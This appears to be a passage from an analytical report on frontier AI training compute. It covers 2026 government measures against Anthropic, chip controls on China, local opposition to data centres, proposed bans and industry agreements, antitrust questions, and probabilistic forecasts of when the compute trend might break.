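| Reach | Example | What the frontier should do |
|---|---|---|
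| One developer | US measures against Anthropic in 2026 | Fall behind by no more than that developer's lead |
| One country | US chip controls on China since 2022 | Change little if developers elsewhere hold the record |
| One layer of supply | Local limits on data centres | Slow down only if buyers can't find another supplier |
| Every frontier developer | A ban, or an agreement to slow down | Slow down for as long as the rule holds |

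The effect also depends on what a measure restricts. A limit on chips or electricity leaves a developer with less hardware for years, while a limit on training lets the developer keep adding hardware. A limit on releases can keep a large model out of the public data without reducing the compute used to train it. Losing customers affects training only later, by reducing the developer's revenue.

### Measures against Anthropic

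In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued two designations, each under a different law. A federal judge struck down one on August 27 (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). An appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25 (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*), and Anthropic then asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

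Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, which was a bigger threat to its compute than losing military customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are all military contractors and together supply most of Anthropic's chips, so strict enforcement could have stopped its training. The judge who struck down the first designation also blocked this order.

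The second measure came from the Commerce Department on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

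Neither measure visibly slowed the growth of Anthropic's compute. Its compute costs rose 77% in the quarter after the directive. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the long-run growth of its compute spending at 4x a year, or about 41% a quarter.

Quarterly costs mostly reflect contracts that Anthropic signed earlier, so its new contracts are better evidence of the March designation's effect. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* reports that Anthropic agreed to buy Google's TPUs in April, ordered two gigawatts of AMD chips in July and signed $80 billion of cloud contracts with Lambda and Nscale in August. Forlini reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, signed between May and October, are worth up to $120.5 billion. Parekh reported in October that Anthropic's capacity would grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and 9.5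 in 2027. That is a 3.6-fold increase in 2026, faster than the yearly tripling that Epoch AI found in OpenAI's power capacity from 2023 to 2025.

Anthropic might have grown even faster without the measures. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The directive lasted 18 days. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, so at the quarter's average rate, even losing all sales for those 18 days would have cost about $2.3 billion, or 3% of the $70.7 billion in obligations that EconoTimes reports for the year after September. The actual loss was probably much smaller. Revenue growth did slow in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to stronger competing models and to customers' dislike of Anthropic's policy of keeping data from Fable for 30 days.

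Anthropic's case is a weak test of how much a government can harm one developer, because the order that could have removed its chips never took full effect and the directive ended before it could affect a new data centre.

A measure against one developer can also worry the others. Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who saw a "chilling effect" on research and thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. If developers expect the government to act unpredictably, an order to one of them can become a common shock. But other developers can also gain from it. The Defense Department said it would use several AI providers in future, so part of Anthropic's lost business was likely to go to its rivals.

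### Chip controls on China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the rules, and a year later the United States restricted those as well. It has since changed the rules several times.

If the controls worked, training compute should have grown more slowly in China than elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that the compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown about 3x a year since late 2021, compared with 5x for models from other countries. Over three years, that difference compounds to a 4.6-fold gap. But the slower growth began almost a year before the controls, so they can't be the only cause. Chinese developers also had less money than the leading American developers, and Nvidia's slower chips remained on sale in China until late 2023.

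DeepSeek's experience suggests that the controls had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 3, released two months later.

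The world frontier kept growing close to fivefold a year until at least mid-2025. This is to be expected when chips are scarce, because other customers can buy what Chinese companies can't. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted countries had been bringing in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had owned 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 instead of about 5%, and total production had been the same, everyone else would have had 16% less. At fivefold annual growth, that equals a delay of under six weeks. Export controls may therefore have raised the American frontier slightly.

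The controls seem to have widened the gap in performance less than the gap in compute, and they have not prevented strong Chinese models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. It never achieved the most severe kind of break-in on a set of 41 software flaws, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 on average. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' ability rather than what ordinary users could do with them.

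The controls also weaken the developers best placed to replace American ones, which makes the frontier depend more on American companies and the laws that govern them.

### Local limits on data centres

On November 3, 2026, American voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures to restrict their construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. At least 47 large American data centre projects had already been delayed, withdrawn or blocked that year.

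When one county refuses a data centre, the developer can often build in another, so the effect is mostly delay. Suppose that opposition makes a quarter of all new capacity open a year late, and that yearly additions would otherwise grow 2.5x a year. The late projects that open in a given year then add only 40% as much capacity as the projects postponed from that year would have added. Total additions are 15% lower than they would have been without the opposition, which puts them about two months behind. If nobody ever built or replaced the delayed projects, additions would be four months behind.

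Developers have more trouble moving a project elsewhere when many places refuse it for the same reason. Rising electricity bills could lead hundreds of local votes to go against new sites, creating a common shock even though no single county matters to the total. We can't observe the effect yet, because a large site that lost approval in November 2026 would probably not have opened until late 2028.

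Developers have started to adapt to construction delays. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported that both companies were seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects were delayed. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, a 25-megawatt site holds about 23,000 H100-equivalents. Seven such sites would have enough computing power to train a model like Grok 4 in three months. Training across seven sites is much harder than training at one because the chips have to exchange updates throughout the run. But small sites can run models for customers, which frees a larger site for training.

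Replacing a whole gigawatt this way would take 40 sites, each with its own power connection and permits. 龙 notes that local opposition, grid connections and shortages of parts threaten the capacity Anthropic has reserved.

Thousands of local governments can each reject a data centre without stopping the trend, but a restriction further up the supply chain would be much harder to avoid. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print them. If Taiwan or the Netherlands limited either company's output, every developer would have to share a smaller supply of chips, so a single decision could slow them all.

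### A ban or pause for every developer

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) explains that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it, so there is no effect on compute to measure.

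An enforced pause would stop new records in the United States, but its lasting effect would depend on whether companies kept buying chips. If a law stopped large training runs for a year but chip purchases continued, developers could start runs as large as they would otherwise have planned once it expired, and the record could return to its old path within months. If the law also stopped new chip purchases, developers would end the year with hardware about a year behind the old path. In practice, a ban on training runs alone would also reduce purchases, since companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training, though they might still buy many to serve customers.

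An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. A run the size of Grok 4's needs around 160,000 H100-equivalents for three months, or roughly a sixth of the million that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. Those companies together own enough chips for such a run, though gathering that many in one place would be difficult, especially with a mixture of chip types.

China would find it harder to keep up with the old trend. If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. A run of that size would need about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for three months, more than China's entire legal stock in December 2025. An American ban could therefore hold the world frontier well below its trend for some time, even if China ignored it.

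A domestic ban would also leave Nvidia with chips to sell. If the United States let Nvidia export them, Chinese developers and others could catch up much sooner. Export controls have little effect on the frontier by themselves, but they would help determine whether the ban worked.

### Agreements among a few rivals

Developers could also agree to slow down without a law. Five developers form only ten pairs, so each can negotiate directly with every other, while a thousand would form almost half a million pairs. Each developer's choice also matters more in a small group. If one of a thousand equal developers stayed out of the agreement, the rest could mostly ignore it, but one of five could hold the training compute record within months, and the others would know this before they signed.

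Concentrated ownership would make compliance with an agreement easier to check. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count, so inspectors could locate most chips from the records of only a few companies. Gigawatt-scale sites are visible from satellites and draw too much power to hide.

It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. A run like Grok 4's would have occupied about 9% of OpenAI's chips for three months at the end of 2025, and the company could have disguised it as work for customers. A run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as large, would have taken 55%, which would be difficult to hide from an inspector who could check how busy the chips were. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on the largest record-setting runs more easily than a freeze at the present level. As companies acquire more chips, though, a run of a given size takes up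 a smaller share of them and becomes easier to hide.

Outsiders have much less information than an inspector would need to verify an agreement. Most of the closed models in Costa's 2026 sample had no public compute estimate. Developers would have to disclose figures they now keep secret, and they might fear that rivals would learn their methods from those figures.

Even a well-monitored agreement gives each member a reason to cheat. In the earlier example with a fixed $100 billion market, two developers that both spend little earn $30 billion each. If one secretly spends more, it earns $40 billion. Once the other responds, both earn $10 billion. A cheater that expects to be caught after a year gains $10 billion once and then loses $20 billion every year, so it does better to keep the agreement if it cares about more than the next year or two.

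A company's reasons for keeping an agreement change if a short lead decides the whole competition. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to go public as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this has little reason to fear retaliation after it has won, and it has good reason to worry that someone else will cheat first.

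According to his summary, the filing also says that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own. Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but thinks the other steps have to cover the whole industry. This position is reasonable for a developer whose rivals could overtake it within months, but also convenient, since every developer can say the same and none has to slow down. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer, which Anthropic didn't join, showed that a developer can stop alone for a short time.

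### Antitrust law and a waiver

Having few developers makes an agreement practical, but also makes it look like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a promise to limit output is a standard example, though each company may decide independently to slow down. In the fixed-market example, both developers earn three times as much when they spend little as when they spend a lot, and customers get weaker models. Even an agreement made for safety could therefore raise developers' profits at customers' expense, which the law exists to prevent.

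On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing AI development as evidence of an illegal agreement. Public statements are weak evidence by themselves, since a person can favour a general slowdown without agreeing to anything. Anthropic also kept going while OpenAI paused, and Google and others raised their spending plans in October, both of which count against the claim.

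The legal risk can discourage cooperation even if the plaintiffs lose, because company lawyers may advise executives not to discuss the subject. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. They may both be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share test methods or warn each other about dangerous behaviour without limiting anyone's output, but a joint cap on training compute would limit output directly and be much harder to defend without a waiver.

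Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which conversations are safe, but their guidance wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. An exemption would offer more protection, but it would also make it easier to hide an ordinary cartel behind a safety agreement. Congress could avoid the problem by setting a compute limit itself, since a company that obeys a law doesn't need an agreement with its competitors.

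### Who could replace a restrained developer

Frontier training compute is concentrated in a few companies, so its growth should be easier for governments to control than a trend with thousands of contributors. The main objection is that if one developer is restrained, someone else would take its place. The strength of this objection depends on how widely the measure applies.

The objection is strong against a measure that restrains one American developer, because such a measure would restrain the frontier only if that developer were far ahead. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were no more than about three months behind OpenAI in total compute at the end of 2025, and rivals could rent the restrained company's chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Cloud companies could also redirect some computing power from other uses, which Epoch AI thinks probably account for most of the total.

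If all American developers had to stop, far fewer could replace them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They conclude that smaller countries can run and adapt AI models on their own computers but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Many of these countries have had more reason to try since June, when the American directive cut off businesses and governments in allied countries without warning. But they would still need chips, and most of the best ones come from American designers. China is the only country likely to replace the American developers within a few years.

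A worldwide slowdown would therefore need the American and Chinese governments to cooperate, and each would face the same temptation as a company in the payoff example. Both treat AI as a national security matter, which raises the expected harm from falling behind. The American government could still slow the frontier considerably alone, because American developers hold most of the computing power and its export controls limit how quickly Chinese developers can catch up. In 2026 it used its powers to stop particular uses and releases of AI, but none of its measures against Anthropic limited training compute.

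## Forecasting a trend that a few firms can change

A forecaster who extends fivefold annual growth to 2030 assumes that a few developers, their lenders and their governments will keep behaving roughly as they did from 2020 to 2025. People have extrapolated training compute since at least 2018, so there is some record of how accurate such forecasts are.

### The record since 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. Compute rose about 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this growth would stop soon. The largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI also warned that past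 trends couldn't show how long the growth would last.

The growth slowed almost at once. GPT-3, released in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-3's release, more than 250 times what GPT-3 used. According to *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, compute doubled less than once in the three years to 2021, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. The post's estimate for a run big enough to rejoin the trend was $200 million to $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5–12 million.

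The 2018 trend had two weaknesses visible at the time. Its last point was AlphaGo Zero, an unusual system which came from one laboratory and which Epoch AI now leaves out of its main trend. Carey (2018) also argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, within two months of the trend's publication, that it was unaffordable. If compute grows tenfold a year and chips improve 1.4x, costs grow about sevenfold a year. At that rate, a run on $5 million of hardware would need the world's whole $1 trillion hardware budget in a little over six years.

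Sceptics did better, but they were only partly right. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) correctly judged that OpenAI's growth rate couldn't last long. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, from the same Georgetown University research centre, suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. Yet the record for training compute rose about 24-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, or 3.9x a year, so anyone who took the slowdown after 2018 for the start of a plateau would also have been badly wrong.

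Projecting from GPT-3 at Epoch AI's growth rate of 4x to 5x a year gives figures close to the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but Epoch derived the rate partly from those models. Later models are a fairer test, because they did not exist in May 2024, when Epoch recommended the rate as a baseline for future growth. For Grok 3, the projection from GPT-3 is 2.1 × 10²⁶ to 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch's estimate is 4.6 × 10²⁶. For Grok 4, the projection is 3.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁶.

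Both of those models came from xAI, founded in 2023, and without them the known record would have fallen short of even 4x growth. So the forecast extrapolated from GPT-3 in 2020 may have succeeded only because a company that did not yet exist later decided to build a very large cluster very quickly.

### Why a good fit says little about the next break

A growth trend can hold steady for decades and then change. In an addendum to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI found that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Had that trend continued, compute would have grown sevenfold over the next six years or so, instead of 300,000-fold.

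OpenAI also noticed that AI's booms and busts had little visible effect on compute before 2012, when it doubled about every two years. Cheaper chips provide roughly that much growth even when budgets stay flat, so funding cuts could do little to slow it. Larger budgets have supplied about three-quarters of the growth since 2020, so a financial crisis today could have a larger effect.

Five years of steady growth, from mid-2020 to mid-2025, are also too few to measure the chance of a break. If that chance were 5% a year, growth would last five years without a break 77% of the time. That figure would be 44% at 15% a year and still 17% at 30%. The record makes a very high chance of a break less likely, but it is only weak evidence for 5% over 15%.

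Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the yearly chance of a break in the trend. It divides the number of past breaks plus one by the number of years plus two. With no breaks in five years, the estimate is 1/7, or 14% a year. Starting in 2010 and counting the slowdown around 2018 gives 2/17, or 12%. Starting in 1959 and also counting the acceleration around 2012 gives about 4%. The estimate depends heavily on which years seem relevant, and growth before 2012 had a different source.

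A break in the trend can be hard to detect even after it has happened. When Epoch AI looked only at notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, its 90% interval for annual growth in training compute ran from 1.5x to 11.8x. A forecaster therefore has to look beyond past compute data for evidence of a coming break.

### When the leading developers run out of spare chips

OpenAI has been able to expand faster than the chip industry because most AI chips were doing something else. In May 2026 Epoch AI worked out how long that could continue. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

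share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

If the two companies' share starts at 20% and grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years and reaches 80% in about 4.8. The 20% start is reasonable because Epoch's later estimates of the two companies' compute put their share between 18% and 24% at the end of 2025.

The result is sensitive to how fast the world total grows. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson found growth of about 3.3x a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown only 2.5x a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at 2.5x a year too. The table also covers all five leading developers, which used about 45% of the total at the end of 2025. It uses an assumed growth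 rate of 4x a year for each group.

| Growth of world total | Two developers: 20% to 40% | Two developers: 20% to 80% | Five developers: 45% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 3x a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 2.5x a year | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

With 3x growth in the world total, the five developers would need every AI chip in the world by autumn 2028. They would run short of chips earlier, because Google and Meta need some for advertising and other users would bid for the rest. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed further, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations.

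The developers' own plans suggest that growth in their computing power may slow before the spare chips run out. Outside forecasts put OpenAI's capacity at 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the figure Epoch uses as an illustration, OpenAI's power capacity would grow about 2.2x during 2027. In 2025 OpenAI got four times the computing power from three times the electricity, and a similar improvement would raise the growth in computing power to 2.9x. With the same improvement, Anthropic's reported plan to go from 5 to 9.5 gigawatts would give about 2.5x.

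Once the spare chips are gone, frontier developers' compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. If chips improve 1.49x a year, growing compute 4x a year would require capex to grow 2.7x a year. If AI capex were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, which is 6–7% of today's gross world product. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

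This would not bring the frontier closer to a many-actor trend. Although thousands of customers contribute to total chip production, all but a few would by then make up only a small part of the total. If OpenAI and Anthropic each used 40% of the world's AI computing power and every other user were tiny, the effective number of users would be about three. World chip production and the frontier developers would then depend equally on each other.

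Suppliers would also gain some control over the trend. Until now, a developer could respond to slow chip production by taking a larger share of the chips. Without that option, a decision by TSMC or a memory maker to delay a factory would directly slow growth in frontier training compute. Developers could still put more of their own chips into one run. At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's chips could have trained a model with more than five times the compute of Grok 4 in three months, an increase equal to about a year of growth at the old rate.

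### Longer runs and longer waits

Longer runs, which supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, are approaching an economic limit. Epoch AI studied 38 leading language models released after 2020 and found that training time grew 1.4x a year. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better algorithms and chips. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, the benefits of starting earlier and later balance when the run lasts

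1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Past a certain length, a training run would produce a worse model than one that started later and finished on the same day. If training time keeps following its trend, the largest runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing made up for it, growth in training compute would slow from 5x to about 3.6x a year, below Epoch's interval of 4x to 6x.

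The date is uncertain partly because record runs don't always follow the average. Grok 4's training run took only a little over 100 days by Epoch's estimate, and training for 8.6 months on the same chips would have used about 2.6 times as much compute. Developers can also compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several sites. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best length for a run further, because developers would gain more by waiting to start.

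Larger clusters also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A developer can rent up to $30 million of chips almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion of them takes about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a site costing $10–30 billion, perhaps with its own power plant, takes two to three. For a project costing around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

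Long waits slow investment because investors prefer to see returns from one project before they pay for a much larger one. By this reasoning, OpenAI's total compute would be worth $1 trillion around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch is more confident about the direction of the effect than its size, and says it might be much smaller. xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, which shows that a determined company can sometimes build much faster than usual.

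The predicted slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's spending by 2026. The article assumed that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2x a year, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

Construction plans show more directly what to expect over the next two years. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On the schedule Epoch published in June, the next site to beat Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents is a Google campus with 2 million in October 2027. Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028. On that schedule, the largest site's computing power would grow about 2.2x a year from November 2026 to January 2028, down from 3.3x.

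Companies can change these plans, and a developer can train across several sites, so the gap in 2027 may not appear in training compute. But the list illustrates one way that having few decision-makers makes forecasting easier. A forecaster can learn most of what is likely to happen to the largest data centre by early 2028 from a few construction sites, but couldn't forecast the wheat harvest by reading every farmer's plans.

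### What slower compute growth would do to capabilities

Many people extrapolate compute to forecast what AI will be able to do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how a slowdown in compute growth would affect one measure of ability, the "time horizon" used by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months.

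In the model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Improving algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take compute, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the result is

growth rate of Y = *c* × growth rate of research compute

where both rates are logarithmic and *c* is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2x a year, for example, the horizon would double every 16 months instead of every seven.

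Whitfill and colleagues then used an OpenAI projection in which the company's compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. This delay is longer because AI reaches the higher success rate later, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

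Both compute and the time horizon grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so their ratio would have been constant whatever the cause. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. After allowing for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon with training compute. This supports the link between the two, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The comparison doesn't test the claim that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows.

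That claim matters most if AI systems start doing much of the research themselves. In the model, compute is the only limit on new ideas, so better software alone cannot cause a rapid acceleration. Progress has also sped up without any known matching acceleration in training compute. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models improved by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The projected delays are therefore more useful as a warning that a compute slowdown could delay progress by years than as predicted dates.

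### A forecast that allows for a break

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that compute per frontier model could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030 without reaching fundamental limits on chip manufacturing or energy. Fivefold annual growth until then would allow training runs about 3,000 times as large. But they also warn that companies may cut their investment sharply if it fails to bring in revenue, and they consider a stall, a slowdown, continued progress and an acceleration all plausible by 2030.

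Forecasters can describe such possibilities as separate scenarios. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training cluster would cost $200 billion by 2030 if trends continued, $30 billion if disappointing progress made investment level off, and $1 trillion if investors expected widespread automation. The projected cost depends heavily on investment, and a reader who wants a single forecast still has to decide how likely each scenario is.

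A simple alternative is to assume that the trend has some chance of breaking each year. Suppose frontier compute grows 5x a year, but at the start of every year there is a 15% chance that growth falls to 2x and stays there. The probability that the trend lasts four years is then 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

| When growth falls to 2x | Probability | Total growth after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 15.0% | 16x |
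| Start of year 2 | 12.8% | 40x |
| Start of year 3 | 10.8% | 100x |
| Start of year 4 | 9.2% | 250x |
| Not within four years | 52.2% | 625x |

The median forecast is still 625x, the same as if we ignored the possibility of a break. The average falls to about 370x, and there is a 39% chance that growth is 100x or less. The range changes most. Without a break, Epoch's interval of 4x to 6x a year implies total growth between 256x and about 1,300x. Allowing for a break lowers the bottom of that range to 16x and hardly changes the top.

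The median is also sensitive to the assumed chance of a break. At 16% a year instead of 15%, the trend is slightly more likely to break than to survive, and the median drops to 250x. Part of that drop comes from allowing breaks only once a year, but longer forecasts also lower the median relative to the unbroken trend. Over five years at 15%, the median is 1,250x, compared with 3,125x if the trend holds.

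The model overstates the effect of most shocks to a single firm, because they delay the frontier without slowing it permanently. A six-month delay would reduce growth from 625x to about 280x. Only something that affects most developers for a long time, such as a lasting loss of investor confidence or an enforced international agreement, would be likely to hold growth at 2x. The model also leaves out upward breaks in the trend, although the one around 2012 was larger than any slowdown since.

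The chance of a break probably varies from year to year. Developers have already financed many of the sites that will open in 2027, while the limits on spare chips and training time are more likely to matter from 2028. A forecaster might therefore use 5% for each of the next two years and 25% for each of the two after that. The trend would still have a 51% chance of lasting all four years. But the chance of a break in the first two years, which leaves total growth at 40x or less, would fall from 28% to 10%.

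Any forecast made in late 2026 also has to start from the current record for training compute, which is unknown. Four years of fivefold annual growth would lead to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if Grok 4 still held the record, or about 3 × 10³⁰ if the record had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4's release. That tenfold difference is as large as the effect of the trend breaking two and a half years early.
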